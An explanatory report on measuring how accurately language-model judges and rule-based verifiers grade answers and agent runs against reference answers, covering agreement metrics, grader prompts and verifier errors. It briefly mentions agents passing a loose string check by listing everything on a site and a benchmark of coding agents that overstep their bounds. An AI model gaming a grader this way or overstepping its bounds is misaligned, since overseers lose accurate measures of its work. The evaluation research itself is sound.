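# How reliably language models grade AI agents' runs and answers against ground truth

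## What a model judge does and how its accuracy is measured

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. An AI agent is such a model connected to tools, so that it can browse websites, edit files or run code over many steps. Developers now often use a second language model, the judge, to decide whether a model's answer is right or whether an agent finished its task. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge". Under the definition in the survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a judge takes a piece of work and any context the developer supplies, and returns a verdict. The verdict may be a score or a pass or fail.

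*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026), for example, tests language models on questions about South Korean fire law that people sent to the National Fire Agency through a government petition portal. The agency's official replies serve as the reference answers. One person asked whether the water inlet of an energy storage system has to be separate or can double as the sprinkler inlet. The agency replied that the code for energy storage facilities requires a separate inlet. A language model cited the sprinkler code instead and concluded that the inlet could be shared. The researchers gave the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, the question, the official reply and the model's answer, and told it to return 1 if the answer was "factually correct and sufficiently comprehensive relative to the gold answer" and 0 otherwise. It returned 0, and the human raters agreed. This grading takes little knowledge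 of fire law because it mostly involves comparing two texts.

Developers also ask judges to grade trajectories, which are full records of what an agent observed, reasoned, did and finally produced during a run. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) is a benchmark, or standard set of tasks, for agents that operate a computer. For each step in a run, which can have hundreds, the judge has to identify which subgoal the step was aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible at the time, and whether the step advanced or completed it.

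Another task is judging groundedness, which means whether a given document supports every claim in a response. A grounded response can still be wrong. For example, South Korea split its fire safety code in two in 2022, and Chae and colleagues note that search engines often rank pages of the old code highest. A response that accurately repeats such a page is grounded in it but may misstate current law.

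Any capable language model can act as the judge. An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download and run, whereas developers can use GPT-4o only through OpenAI's servers. A reasoning model is trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each next word. Because of this randomness, a judge may grade the same answer differently on a second try.

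### Why developers use judges at all

A program that compares strings is cheaper than a judge and easier to inspect, but it can reject correct answers that are worded differently from the reference. In an example from *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), the reference answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation", and an exact comparison rejects "the FBI" and "F.B.I." A looser rule can accept wrong answers. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, accepts some answers if they contain the right string, and *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) points out that an agent can pass such a check by listing everything on the site.

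The same work describes an agent that had to find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer was 63 minutes. The agent replied that the walk takes 45 minutes and the drive 8, a total of 53, which is wrong. If it had given 18 minutes for the drive, the answer would have been right, but a search for "63" would still have rejected it because the reply didn't state the total.

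Scripts that inspect the final state of a machine make similar errors. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 runs that the scripts of five benchmarks had recorded as failures, and found that the agent had done the task in 16 of them. Eight of the 16 came from the desktop benchmark OSWorld, whose scripts did not recognize valid solutions that the script writers had not foreseen. Five came from the 23 WebArena runs, where string matching had rejected acceptable answers. The scripts of WorkArena, which check fields in business records, made no such error in 24 runs, so hand-written rules can work when the task specifies the result precisely. The audit sampled only recorded failures, so it does not measure how often scripts pass bad work.

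String comparison can also do about as well as a judge. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) compared automatic graders with a human on short trivia answers. Judges built on GPT-5.4-mini and the small open-weight Llama-3.1-8B were among the best, but so was a plain word-overlap score with a very lenient cut-off. With a stricter cut-off, the same score fell into the middle group, so the method depends on finding the right one. Exact matching was among the worst. A common compromise is to use both methods. For search questions, *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) runs an exact match first and calls a GPT-5.6 judge only when the match fails. The judge can then accept correct answers that the matcher rejected, but it can't catch wrong answers that the matcher accepted.

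People could grade all of this, but it takes a lot of work. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), three experts graded each of 1,994 answers, 5,982 grades in all, after training and a 350-task pilot. That is feasible once, but hardly every time a developer changes a model. Ilia and Aziz found 67 papers on measuring uncertainty in generated text, of which 61 had automated the decision about which answers were correct. Only 14 of those 61 had checked the automatic grader against people.

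### Counting a judge's errors

Such a check takes work that people have already graded and compares the judge's verdicts with the human labels. Treat "correct" as the label of interest. A false pass is then a verdict of "correct" on work that people marked wrong, and a false fail is a verdict of "wrong" on work that they marked correct. (Many papers write "false positive" and "false negative".) Chae and colleagues made this comparison for GPT-4o's answers to the fire-law questions, with GPT-4o also acting as the judge:

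| | Human label: correct | Human label: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% (false passes) |
| Judge: wrong | 10.8% (false fails) | 27.1% |

Write $TP$ for work that both pass, $TN$ for work that both fail, $FP$ for false passes and $FN$ for false fails. Raw agreement is $TP + TN$ as a share of everything, in this case 88.3%. Precision is the share of the judge's passes that are right, and recall the share of truly correct work that the judge passes:

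$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} = \frac{61.2}{62.1} \approx 0.99 \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = \frac{61.2}{72.0} = 0.85$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either is low:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN} \approx 0.91$$

With "wrong" as the label of interest, F1 is about 0.82. Macro-F1 is the average of F1 over all the labels, about 0.87 for this judge. Benchmarks with imbalanced labels often use macro-F1, as *OSWorld-Pro* does, because it gives a rare label the same weight as a common one.

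None of these figures allows for luck. Two graders who never looked at the answers would still agree on some of them, and Cohen's kappa subtracts that share:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the share of answers on which the two graders agree. $P_e$ is the share on which they would agree by luck alone, given how often each grader uses each label. The judge passed 62.1% of the answers and the humans passed 72.0%. If both assigned labels at random at those rates, they would agree on "correct" for 0.621 × 0.720, or 44.7%, of the answers and on "wrong" for 0.379 × 0.280, or 10.6%. Chance agreement is therefore about 55.3%, and kappa is (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553), or about 0.74. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance level. By a common convention, 0.41 to 0.60 counts as "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial" and anything higher as "almost perfect".

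More than nine in ten of the judge's errors are false fails, which the single number doesn't show. As a result, a developer who relied on this judge would report that GPT-4o got 62.1% of the questions right, when people put it at 72.0%. In one false fail, someone had asked whether there are places in a building's open-air vehicle ramps that don't need a fire detector. The reference answer, an official reply, named one likely exemption and advised consulting the local fire station. GPT-4o listed that exemption along with seven others. The human raters accepted its answer, but the judge rejected it. The researchers think this was probably because GPT-4o gave a list where the reference gave advice.

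Not all judges are strict. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small open-weight judges on mathematics and general reasoning, and roughly 60 to 65% of the errors made by the best three were false passes. Chae and colleagues also do not state how many answers their percentages are based on, so the 0.9% could come from very few cases.

### When one label is rare

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and succeeds at 5. A judge that fails every run without reading it agrees with the human labels 95% of the time. Its recall is 0, and its precision is undefined because it passed nothing. Chance agreement is also 95%, because a judge that fails every run will always match the 95 failures, so its kappa is exactly 0. A second judge passes three of the five successes and two of the failures. Its agreement is 96%, only one point higher, but its kappa is 0.58.

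Takami, Tateisi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions*, had two members of their team grade models' answers to questions from a Japanese national school assessment. On GPT-5's ten open-ended mathematics answers, the raters agreed 70% of the time, with a kappa of 0.00. These figures and the average pass rate of 85% imply that one rater passed all ten answers and the other passed seven. A rater who passes everything agrees with a colleague exactly as often as the colleague passes an answer, so this agreement is not evidence that the two see the same faults. On GPT-4o's ten answers to the same questions, the raters also agreed 70% of the time, but passes and fails were about evenly mixed and kappa was 0.40. Elsewhere in the study, both raters failed all four answers from one model. Agreement was then 100%, but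 kappa was undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

Kappa also has the opposite weakness, because when a label is rare it depends on only a few cases. If the judge in the earlier example had missed one more of the five successes, its kappa would have dropped from 0.58 to 0.42. Dong and colleagues could avoid this by choosing which runs people reviewed, but in a benchmark of misconduct the number of violations depends on how often agents commit them. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which looks for coding agents that overstep their bounds, reports a kappa of 0.85 between Gemini-3-Flash and human annotators on one kind of violation and −0.01 and −0.02 on two others. The paper explains that agents rarely commit the latter two in some of the tasks, so a few disagreements greatly lower kappa even when raw agreement is high.

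For this reason some researchers drop kappa when labels are skewed. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports raw agreement with two substitutes, PABAK and Gwet's AC1, which estimate chance agreement differently. But like raw agreement, these can give a high score to a judge that never identifies the rare label. PABAK for two labels is twice the raw agreement minus 1, so the judge that failed all 100 runs would score 0.90. When one label is rare, it is safest to publish the four counts, from which a reader can calculate recall on that label.

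### How well people agree with one another

All these measures use human labels as the standard, but people disagree about what is correct. If two careful graders reach a kappa of 0.80 with each other, it makes little sense to require 0.95 between a judge and either of them. Researchers therefore usually compare the judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. Formal tests of whether a judge may replace a human grader start from the same comparison.

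For answers graded against a reference, Han and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.801 between pairs of their experts. The two raters in the fire-law study reached 0.88, so a second person would have matched the human labels better than the judge did, at 0.74, despite the judge's 88% agreement. Other judges come closer to the level of agreement between people. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge looking for rubric violations in models' responses reached 0.71 with people, who reached 0.76 with one another. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports 0.77 for one of its judges, where pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.88. Another of its judges scored 0.82, at the bottom of the experts' range of 0.82 to 0.91.

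The level of human agreement against which a model judge is compared varies with the material. Ilia and Aziz's two graders had a kappa of 0.88 on trivia questions and 0.75 on deliberately ambiguous ones. In the audit by Dong and colleagues, two groups of people reached a kappa of only 0.59, on a set that included every run on which two model judges had disagreed.

A judge's measured agreement with people also depends on which people are chosen. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used an open-weight judge to score 1,600 summaries of news articles that both experts and paid crowdworkers had rated. The judge's scores correlated at 0.55 with the experts' ratings and at 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. Carelessness among the crowdworkers does not explain the gap, since one crowdworker's ratings predicted the others' at about 0.62, and the experts' ratings predicted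 the crowdworkers' no better than the judge's scores did. Correlation is a looser measure than kappa, because a judge that scores every answer too low by the same amount can still correlate perfectly with people. The quality of a summary is also more a matter of taste than factual correctness is, so a gap this wide is less likely when graders have a reference answer. Even so, a judge's agreement "with humans" is hard to interpret without knowing who the humans were and what instructions they had.

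## Grading a final answer against a reference answer

Many judges only compare a short final answer with a reference answer. One widely reused prompt comes from SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues designed the questions to be easy to grade (*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, 2024). Each question, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, has a single answer that should not change over time. The researchers kept a question only if two people independently gave the same answer.

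### The SimpleQA grader

The prompt contains instructions, worked examples, the question, the reference answer and the answer to grade. The judge, a ChatGPT model, returns a letter that stands for one of three labels. The table illustrates the labels with a question about which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst.

| Label | When it applies | Example |
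|---|---|---|
| Correct | The answer contains all of the reference and contradicts none of it | "Wout Weghorst" |
| Incorrect | Something in the answer contradicts the reference, even if hedged | "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" |
| Not attempted | The answer lacks some or all of the reference but doesn't contradict it | "I don't know the answer to that question" |

The third label separates "I don't know" responses from made-up answers. The rest of the prompt covers borderline cases. Capitalization, word order and misspelled names don't matter. If the question asks for a city, "San Francisco" matches "San Francisco, California". A number has to be right to the last significant figure of the reference, so for a reference of "120k" the judge should accept 115k and 124k but reject 113k.

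Some of the examples are hard to reconcile with the rules. One accepts 1.75 for a height of 1.73 meters because the question already specifies meters, although 1.75 breaks the rule on significant figures. In another, which asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, the bare answer "Malia" counts as incorrect, but an answer that names Malia and admits to not knowing the other child's name counts as not attempted. Neither answer contradicts the reference outright, so the judge must infer from the examples that giving one name without a caveat implies there is only one child. Partly correct answers like these often need their own labels.

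Wei and colleagues read 100 answers under each of the grader's three labels and disagreed with two of the 300 verdicts. They did not formally study the grader's accuracy.

Other researchers have reused the SimpleQA prompt or its labels. *SealQA* (2025), a benchmark for models that can search the web, uses the prompt with GPT-4o mini as the judge. *Cortex* (2026) uses a much shorter prompt with the same three labels but defines them differently. It counts incomplete answers as incorrect and uses "not attempted" for refusals and answers too vague to make a claim. Under SimpleQA's 2024 definitions, an incomplete answer is "not attempted" if it doesn't contradict the reference answer. Two papers can therefore report different shares of "incorrect" answers for the same model on the same questions.

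### From labels to a score

Let $c$, $i$ and $n$ be the numbers of correct, incorrect and not-attempted answers. Wei and colleagues calculate the share of all questions that the model got right, $c/(c+i+n)$, and the share it got right among those it attempted, $c/(c+i)$. Their F-score is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F = \frac{2c}{2c+2i+n}$$

This F-score has the same form as the F1 used to test judges, but it measures the model that answers the questions. GPT-4o got 38.2% right and 60.8% wrong, and hardly ever declined. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong, and declined the other 35.0%. GPT-4o leads by 9.3 points on the share of correct answers, but by only 3.4 points on the F-score (38.4 against 35.0).

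The F-score still rewards guessing. Wei and colleagues show that a model always raises its expected score by guessing when it is more than 50% sure. The threshold works out to be lower, at half the model's current F-score, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet would gain from any guess with a better than 18% chance of being right. They propose instead subtracting $p$ points for each wrong answer. With $p = 1$, GPT-4o scores −22.6 per 100 questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet −7.2, which reverses their F-score order. With $p = 9$, a model must get more than 90% of its attempts right to score above zero, and none of the eight models they tested did. Under such a penalty, a judge that confuses "incorrect" with "not attempted" distorts the score even if it identifies every correct answer.

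### Changes in FACTS Parametric

Google's FACTS Parametric benchmark has 2,104 factual questions that models answer without searching. To grade the answers, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (*The FACTS Leaderboard*, 2025) adapted the SimpleQA prompt by changing some of the examples and adding a fourth label, "unknown", for cases where the judge is unsure whether the answer and the reference agree. They report that this made an already accurate grader more accurate. The headline score counts only "correct" verdicts, so an "unknown" lowers the score as much as an "incorrect".

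The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, grades each answer pass or fail three times, and the answer's score is the share of passes. Cheng and colleagues also tried a mixed panel that took one grade each from Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4. The panel ranked the tested models in the same order, so the team kept Gemini alone for simplicity. This is good evidence for the ranking but weaker evidence for the scores, because equally lenient judges would inflate every score without changing the order.

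### Grader prompts for search agents

A search agent often returns a long explanation with the answer somewhere inside it, so the judge first has to find the answer. BrowseComp, another OpenAI benchmark, has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, built a version with 830 of the questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Their judge, GPT-4.1, follows these steps:

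1. Copy the final answer out of the response, or write "None" if there isn't one.
2. Explain whether it differs meaningfully from the reference answer.
3. Return "yes" if the two match, allowing a small margin for numbers, and "no" otherwise.
4. Copy the agent's stated confidence, or write 100 if it gave none.

The prompt forbids the judge from solving the problem or arguing for a different answer. Chen and colleagues use the confidence figure to test calibration, meaning whether answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The prompt has no "not attempted" label, so an agent that gives up gets the same "no" as one that answers wrongly.

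This prompt is still used almost word for word, for example in *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026). Other papers have changed how strict it is. Chen and colleagues require a "no" for any inconsistency or ambiguity. In *DAGent* (2026), the judge may answer "no" only if the answer is wrong, contradicts the reference or lacks essential identifying information, so more doubtful cases pass. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) allows abbreviations and aliases but not imprecise answers. *SAGE* (2026) accepts a match with any item on a list of correct answers. *ContextBudget* (2026) allows more detail than the reference contains if the extra detail is correct, though the judge often can't check this using the reference alone.

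Papers also use different judges. *DAGent* uses GPT-4o-mini and calls GPT-4.1 for borderline cases, *ContextBudget* uses the open-weight Qwen3-32B, and *BrowseMaster* (2025) uses xVerify-9B, a small model trained to check answers. Scores from different papers are therefore not strictly comparable, even on the same questions. *ContextBudget* reports that two judges with identical prompts differed by less than 1%. This suggests the grading is repeatable, but two judges with the same prompt can make the same mistakes.

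### Matching and judging without a reference

All of these prompts have the judge check whether an answer matches the reference, while a judge without a reference has to decide whether the answer is right. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) call the first task answer matching and argue that it is usually much easier than the second.

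One of their exam questions asks for the total change in entropy when nitrogen gas doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The reference answer is 0, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. Google's Gemma 3 calculated the change for the gas alone and answered 2.89 J/K. A judge with the reference answer only has to compare 2.89 with 0. Without the reference, the judge has to recognize that "total" includes the surroundings, and it could easily make the same mistake as Gemma. Chandak and colleagues also found that models verified proposed answers to such questions about as well as they answered the questions themselves. So a judge without a reference is likely to struggle on the same questions as the models it grades.

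Matching an answer to a reference is no longer easier than checking it directly when many answers are valid. Suppose the task is to draw a network in which the shortest route between two points has a given length. Countless networks qualify, and a judge that compares the answer with one reference network would reject nearly all of them. Even recognizing the same network with its points relabeled can be hard. Checking the answer directly is simple because a standard algorithm finds the shortest route. In much of programming, too, running the code is a better test than comparing it with a reference solution. Ordinary question answering has a milder form of this problem when references omit valid answers.

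### How much the reference helps

Chandak and colleagues tested the difference first on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. The answers are numbers or formulas, so a rule-based program could supply the ground truth. They measured agreement with Scott's pi, which has the same form as Cohen's kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. If the two graders pass shares $p$ and $q$ of the answers, its estimate is

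$$P_e = \left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2 + \left(1-\frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2$$

Kappa uses each grader's own pass rate, whereas pi uses the average of the two. Pi is never higher than kappa, and the gap grows as the pass rates differ more, so pi penalizes a judge that is too lenient or too strict overall. The gap is usually small. For the judge in the fire-law study, kappa is 0.738 and pi is 0.735.

| Grading method on MATH | Scott's pi |
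|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 with the reference answer | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B with the reference answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, with the model judging each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

Both judges are open-weight models. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, about 400 times as many as Qwen3-1.7B, but having the reference answer mattered far more than the judge's size. Multiple choice did badly mainly because a model can often pick the right option without being able to produce the answer.

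A rule-based program can already grade MATH, so it is more useful to test language models as graders on answers in ordinary language. Chandak and colleagues did this with questions from two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, after removing the options. Two of the researchers graded 800 responses on MMLU-Pro, 200 from each of four models, and 792 on GPQA-Diamond, where the same models each answered all 198 questions. They then kept only the questions that both considered specific enough to answer without options and that both thought had a single right answer, which left 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond.

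On these questions, judges with the reference answer agreed with people almost as well as the two people agreed with each other. This was true even of Qwen3-4B, and larger DeepSeek and Llama models fell within the range of human disagreement. Judges without the reference agreed less well with people. When DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini graded without it, more than 80% of their errors were wrong answers marked correct.

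The comparison favors matching somewhat. The human graders compared each response with the reference, since few people could solve such a range of expert questions. Their labels therefore record whether a response matched, which is what a matching judge has to decide. If a reference was wrong, a correct verdict from a judge without it could have been counted as a mistake. This is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one on MATH, but it means the study can't show how well matching judges grade when the reference is wrong. The filtering also removed many questions in law, psychology and history, where a unique answer is less common. The researchers didn't test answers written to fool the judge, for example by listing several possibilities.

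*No Free Labels* (Krumdick and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that, on business and finance questions, small judges with a reference answer graded better than larger judges without one. The benefit of a reference is therefore not limited to trivia, since some of these questions need more than a name or a number. One asks for a comparison of three methods of accounting for one company's stake in another.

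### A recent GPT judge on harder comparisons

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol as a judge on a more difficult kind of matching. Their benchmark has 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which published sources disagree. One asks how many votes in favor were reported at a marriage bill's first reading in New Zealand's parliament. Some reports give 78 and others 80, and the reference contains both. The judge identifies exactly what the question asks for, checks the response for each reference answer, looks for contradictions, and then assigns full, partial or no credit.

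Three graduate students graded responses from four leading models with the same labels. Depending on the model, GPT-5.6-Sol, the judge, agreed with them on 90.1 to 93.4% of responses, with a kappa of 0.82 to 0.88. It gave all four models full credit more often than the students did, by an average of 1.4 percentage points. That is almost as large as the 1.5-point gap the students found between the two lowest-ranked models, but the judge still ranked the four in the same order because its errors ran in the same direction for every model. The difference was largest, at 2.0 points, for GPT-5.6-Sol's own responses, though a single model is too little to establish favoritism.

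### When the reference answer is wrong

A judge that checks whether an answer matches a reference treats the reference as true. If the reference is wrong, the judge fails right answers and passes answers that repeat the mistake. Comparing its verdicts with human labels won't reveal these errors if the labelers used the same reference.

Chen and colleagues found errors of this kind when they checked BrowseComp's questions against documents. One question asks for a book whose author later returned to acting, but the author and the actor are two people with the same name. Another asks for the username of the person who wrote a story on an internet forum, but the forum credits three usernames and the reference answer gives only one. The researchers removed 13 questions with ambiguities like this one.

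Wei and colleagues estimated how common such problems are in SimpleQA. They had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions, then examined the 56 answers that the judge marked incorrect. The judge was wrong about 15 of them, which did match the reference. In another 13, the third person had made a mistake, such as giving only a year when the question also asked for a month. The other 28 came from faults in the benchmark. For example, some questions didn't specify whether a distance was by road or by air, and reputable sources gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. Wei and colleagues therefore put the benchmark's error rate at about 3%, assuming that the judge passed no answers it should have marked incorrect.

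Fewer than a quarter of those "incorrect" verdicts reflected a mistake by the person answering. This is compatible with the two disagreements in 300 that Wei and colleagues found when they read models' answers. The judge wrongly failed 15 of about 959 answers that matched the reference, or 1.6%. For GPT-4o, which got about 38% of the questions right, that rate would add only about 0.6 points to the 61% marked incorrect. For a model that gets nearly everything right, wrongly failed answers and faulty questions would make up most recorded errors, so a lead of a point or two near the top of such a benchmark is weak evidence that one model knows more than another.

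Benchmark designers can reduce the problem by checking references more carefully. Cheng and colleagues had three people verify each question and answer in FACTS Parametric, and some references include a range, such as 203 to 206 °C for the boiling point of triphosgene. Pan and colleagues instead include every account they could verify. Including every account changes what the score measures, because a model has to know what different sources report to get full credit. For Mother Teresa's date of birth, their reference lists both August 26 and August 27, 1910. Models with full credit typically explained that she was born on the 26th and baptized on the 27th. A model that gives only the 26th gets partial credit, even though its answer is correct.

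## Answers that mean the same but are written differently

A correct answer may use different words or notation from a correct reference answer. A verifier is a program or model that checks whether an answer matches the reference. A rule-based verifier compares text or formulas using hand-written rules. A model-based verifier is a language model, either a general model prompted to do the comparison (an ordinary judge) or a smaller one trained to do it.

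### Kinds of difference

The table shows the verdicts to expect from a typical rule-based verifier, a strong model judge and a careful human.

| Difference | Reference answer | Answer to grade | Rule-based verifier | Model judge | Careful human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | ethanol | ethyl alcohol | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Number format or unit | $\pi/4$ | 45° | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Algebraic form | $\binom{n}{4}$ | $\frac{n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)}{24}$ | Fail | Pass | Pass |
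| Renamed variable | $\prod_{n \ge 1} \frac{1}{1-t^n}$ | $\prod_{m=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{1-t^m}$ | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Order within a set | (1, 7, 103, 105) and (3, 5, 101, 107) | The same two lists, second one first | Depends on the program | Pass | Pass |
| Finer than the reference | 1879 | March 14, 1879 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Coarser than the reference | March 14, 1879 | 1879 | Fail | Usually fail | Depends on the question |

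The human verdicts depend on what the question asked. In the 45° example, from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the question asks for an acute angle and doesn't specify radians. An answer that gives only a year is enough if the question asks for a year, but not if it asks for a day. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *CompassVerifier* that even an equivalent formula should fail when the task is to simplify an expression. A model that repeats $(x^2-1)/(x-1)$ when asked to simplify it has given something equal to the right answer without doing the task.

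Judges therefore do better when the prompt states such rules. The prompt in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) instructs the judge to ignore the order of a list unless the answer is an ordered tuple or vector, since (3, 5) and (5, 3) are different points. A prompt for science olympiad questions, reproduced in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), instructs the judge to accept 6.69 for 6.7, other names for the same compound, and answers that match after unit conversion.

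Judges also reject paraphrases and less specific answers that people accept. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) give two cases in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*. One question asks which team is nicknamed "Black Caps". The references name the New Zealand national cricket team, and the answer was "New Zealand Cricket". Another asks where in Australia Dame Edna Everage comes from. The references give Moonee Ponds, a suburb of Melbourne, and the answer was "Melbourne". A judge that saw only the references marked both answers wrong, but human annotators marked them correct.

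### How rule-based verifiers compare expressions

Math-Verify, an open-source program from the company Hugging Face, is a widely used rule-based verifier for mathematics. According to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, the program cleans up the notation of the extracted answer, for example by removing styling commands and handling units. It then uses a grammar to convert the text into an expression in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, and compares that expression with the reference answer.

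One way to make the comparison is to subtract one expression from the other and simplify the result, as in *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026). The answer passes if nothing is left:

$$\frac{n(n+1)}{2} - \left(\frac{n^2}{2} + \frac{n}{2}\right) = 0$$

Each step can produce false fails. The program may misread the notation. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the reference was $-4n\mathrm{i}$ and the answer was $-4in$. The comparison failed because the symbols were in a different order and the imaginary unit was in a different typeface. The renamed product in the table comes from the same paper, and its reference also began with the words "The generating function is", which the program could not interpret. Even when the program reads both expressions correctly,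 the algebra library may fail to simplify their difference to zero when they are equal. And a program that compares answers without the question can't use context. If it discards the degree sign as a unit, it compares 45 with 0.785.

Some verifiers use hardly any algebra to compare answers. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) standardizes the notation of answers to competition mathematics problems and then compares them as text, with an exception for plain decimals. Under this rule, two ways of typesetting the fraction ½ match, but ½ and 0.5 do not. The paper acknowledges that this may mislabel equivalent answers.

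How often rules fail depends heavily on the kind of answer. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), which uses questions from South Korea's university entrance exam, rules and a GPT-5 judge agreed on 99.31% of 70,431 responses to questions with whole-number answers. The judge was more lenient in 351 of the 483 disagreements. The rules could not grade another quarter of the responses because they could not find a final answer.

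Huang and colleagues tested three rule-based verifiers on responses from an open-weight reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. GPT-4o supplied the ground-truth labels, which agreed with those of two people on a sample of 1,000 responses (kappa 0.93). Precision was at least 0.99 on all four mathematics datasets. Math-Verify's recall was about 0.95 on three of the datasets and 0.88 on the hardest. On a wider mix of questions, including physics and finance, recall fell to between 0.35 and 0.58, depending on the verifier. Recall was also lower for responses from stronger models, which solve more of the problems with complicated answers. A rule-based verifier can therefore understate progress by rejecting a larger share of right answers as models improve.

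Rule-based checkers also vary widely in how many right answers they recognize. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them on 750 responses to problems chosen because their answers are hard to verify. The strictest recognized 10.1% of the right answers, the Math-Verify library 38.6%, and a module from the training toolkit verl 68.4%. Precision was above 96% for all three. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained as a verifier did worse than the verl module on both measures, recognizing 49.5% of the right answers with a precision of 89.3%.

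Such errors can change a benchmark's results a great deal. *StudyBench* (2026) applies rules first and sends every rejected answer to a DeepSeek judge. On 6,720 graded answers from the small model Qwen3-8B, the rules accepted 739, and the judge accepted another 1,753, including intervals written as inequalities. The judge raised the model's score from 11% to 37%. The paper's figure of 29.65% for the rules' recall assumes that the judge was always right. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the company used Math-Verify to regrade all 3,751 models on its public leaderboard of open-weight models because the earlier mathematics scoring was broken.

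### When judges pass too much

Model judges can make the opposite error and accept an answer they should reject. Tao and colleagues compared OpenAI's reasoning model o3 with the three rule-based checkers on six example answers, and o3 accepted all six. One of those answers only partly matched the reference, a long list of number triples. All three checkers rejected it, and a careful human would too if the problem asked for every solution.

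In another example, the reference is the family of functions $f(x) = ax + b$, where $b$ is any integer and $a$ is a positive integer that meets a special condition. The answer was $f(n) = cn + d$, with $d$ any integer and $c$ having no prime factor above $10^{100}$. o3 passed it, as did one of the three checkers. Tao and colleagues cite both examples as signs that o3 may give too much credit, but this one is less clearly an error. The variable names don't matter, and the conditions appear to match, except that the answer doesn't say $c$ must be positive.

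Six selected examples can't show how often o3 is too lenient. Aggarwal and colleagues provide better evidence with Principia VerifyBench, a test set for verifiers. Its answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices and piecewise functions, which people can write in many valid ways. The researchers generated responses with OpenAI's open-weight models GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B and graded them with both Math-Verify and o3. They then sampled 200 cases in which the two graders disagreed, 100 where only Math-Verify passed the answer and 100 where only o3 did. Two people labeled each case, and the researchers kept the 168 on which both people agreed.

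The error counts below follow from the precision and recall that Aggarwal and colleagues report:

| Verifier | Agreement with human labels | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.24% | 2 | 6 |
| o3 | 94.05% | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.26% | 8 | 5 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 91.66% | 4 | 10 |
| Math-Verify | 5.95% | 88 | 70 |

On these cases, o3 wrongly accepted answers no more often than it wrongly rejected them. GPT-OSS-120B made only two fewer errors than o3, which is too small a difference to rank them, and it was grading some of its own responses. The researchers chose only cases where Math-Verify and o3 disagreed, so Math-Verify could be right only where o3 was wrong. Since o3 scored 94.05%, Math-Verify scored 5.95%, which is little evidence of how well it grades ordinary answers. The selection also leaves out answers that both misjudged in the same way, which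 inflates o3's score.

The false passes are more surprising. Math-Verify passed 93 of the 168 answers, but people rejected 88 of those. Huang and colleagues found almost no false passes, but they tested simpler answers. So a pass from a rule-based verifier is less trustworthy when the answer is a complicated expression, although a sample of disagreements can't show how common false passes are.

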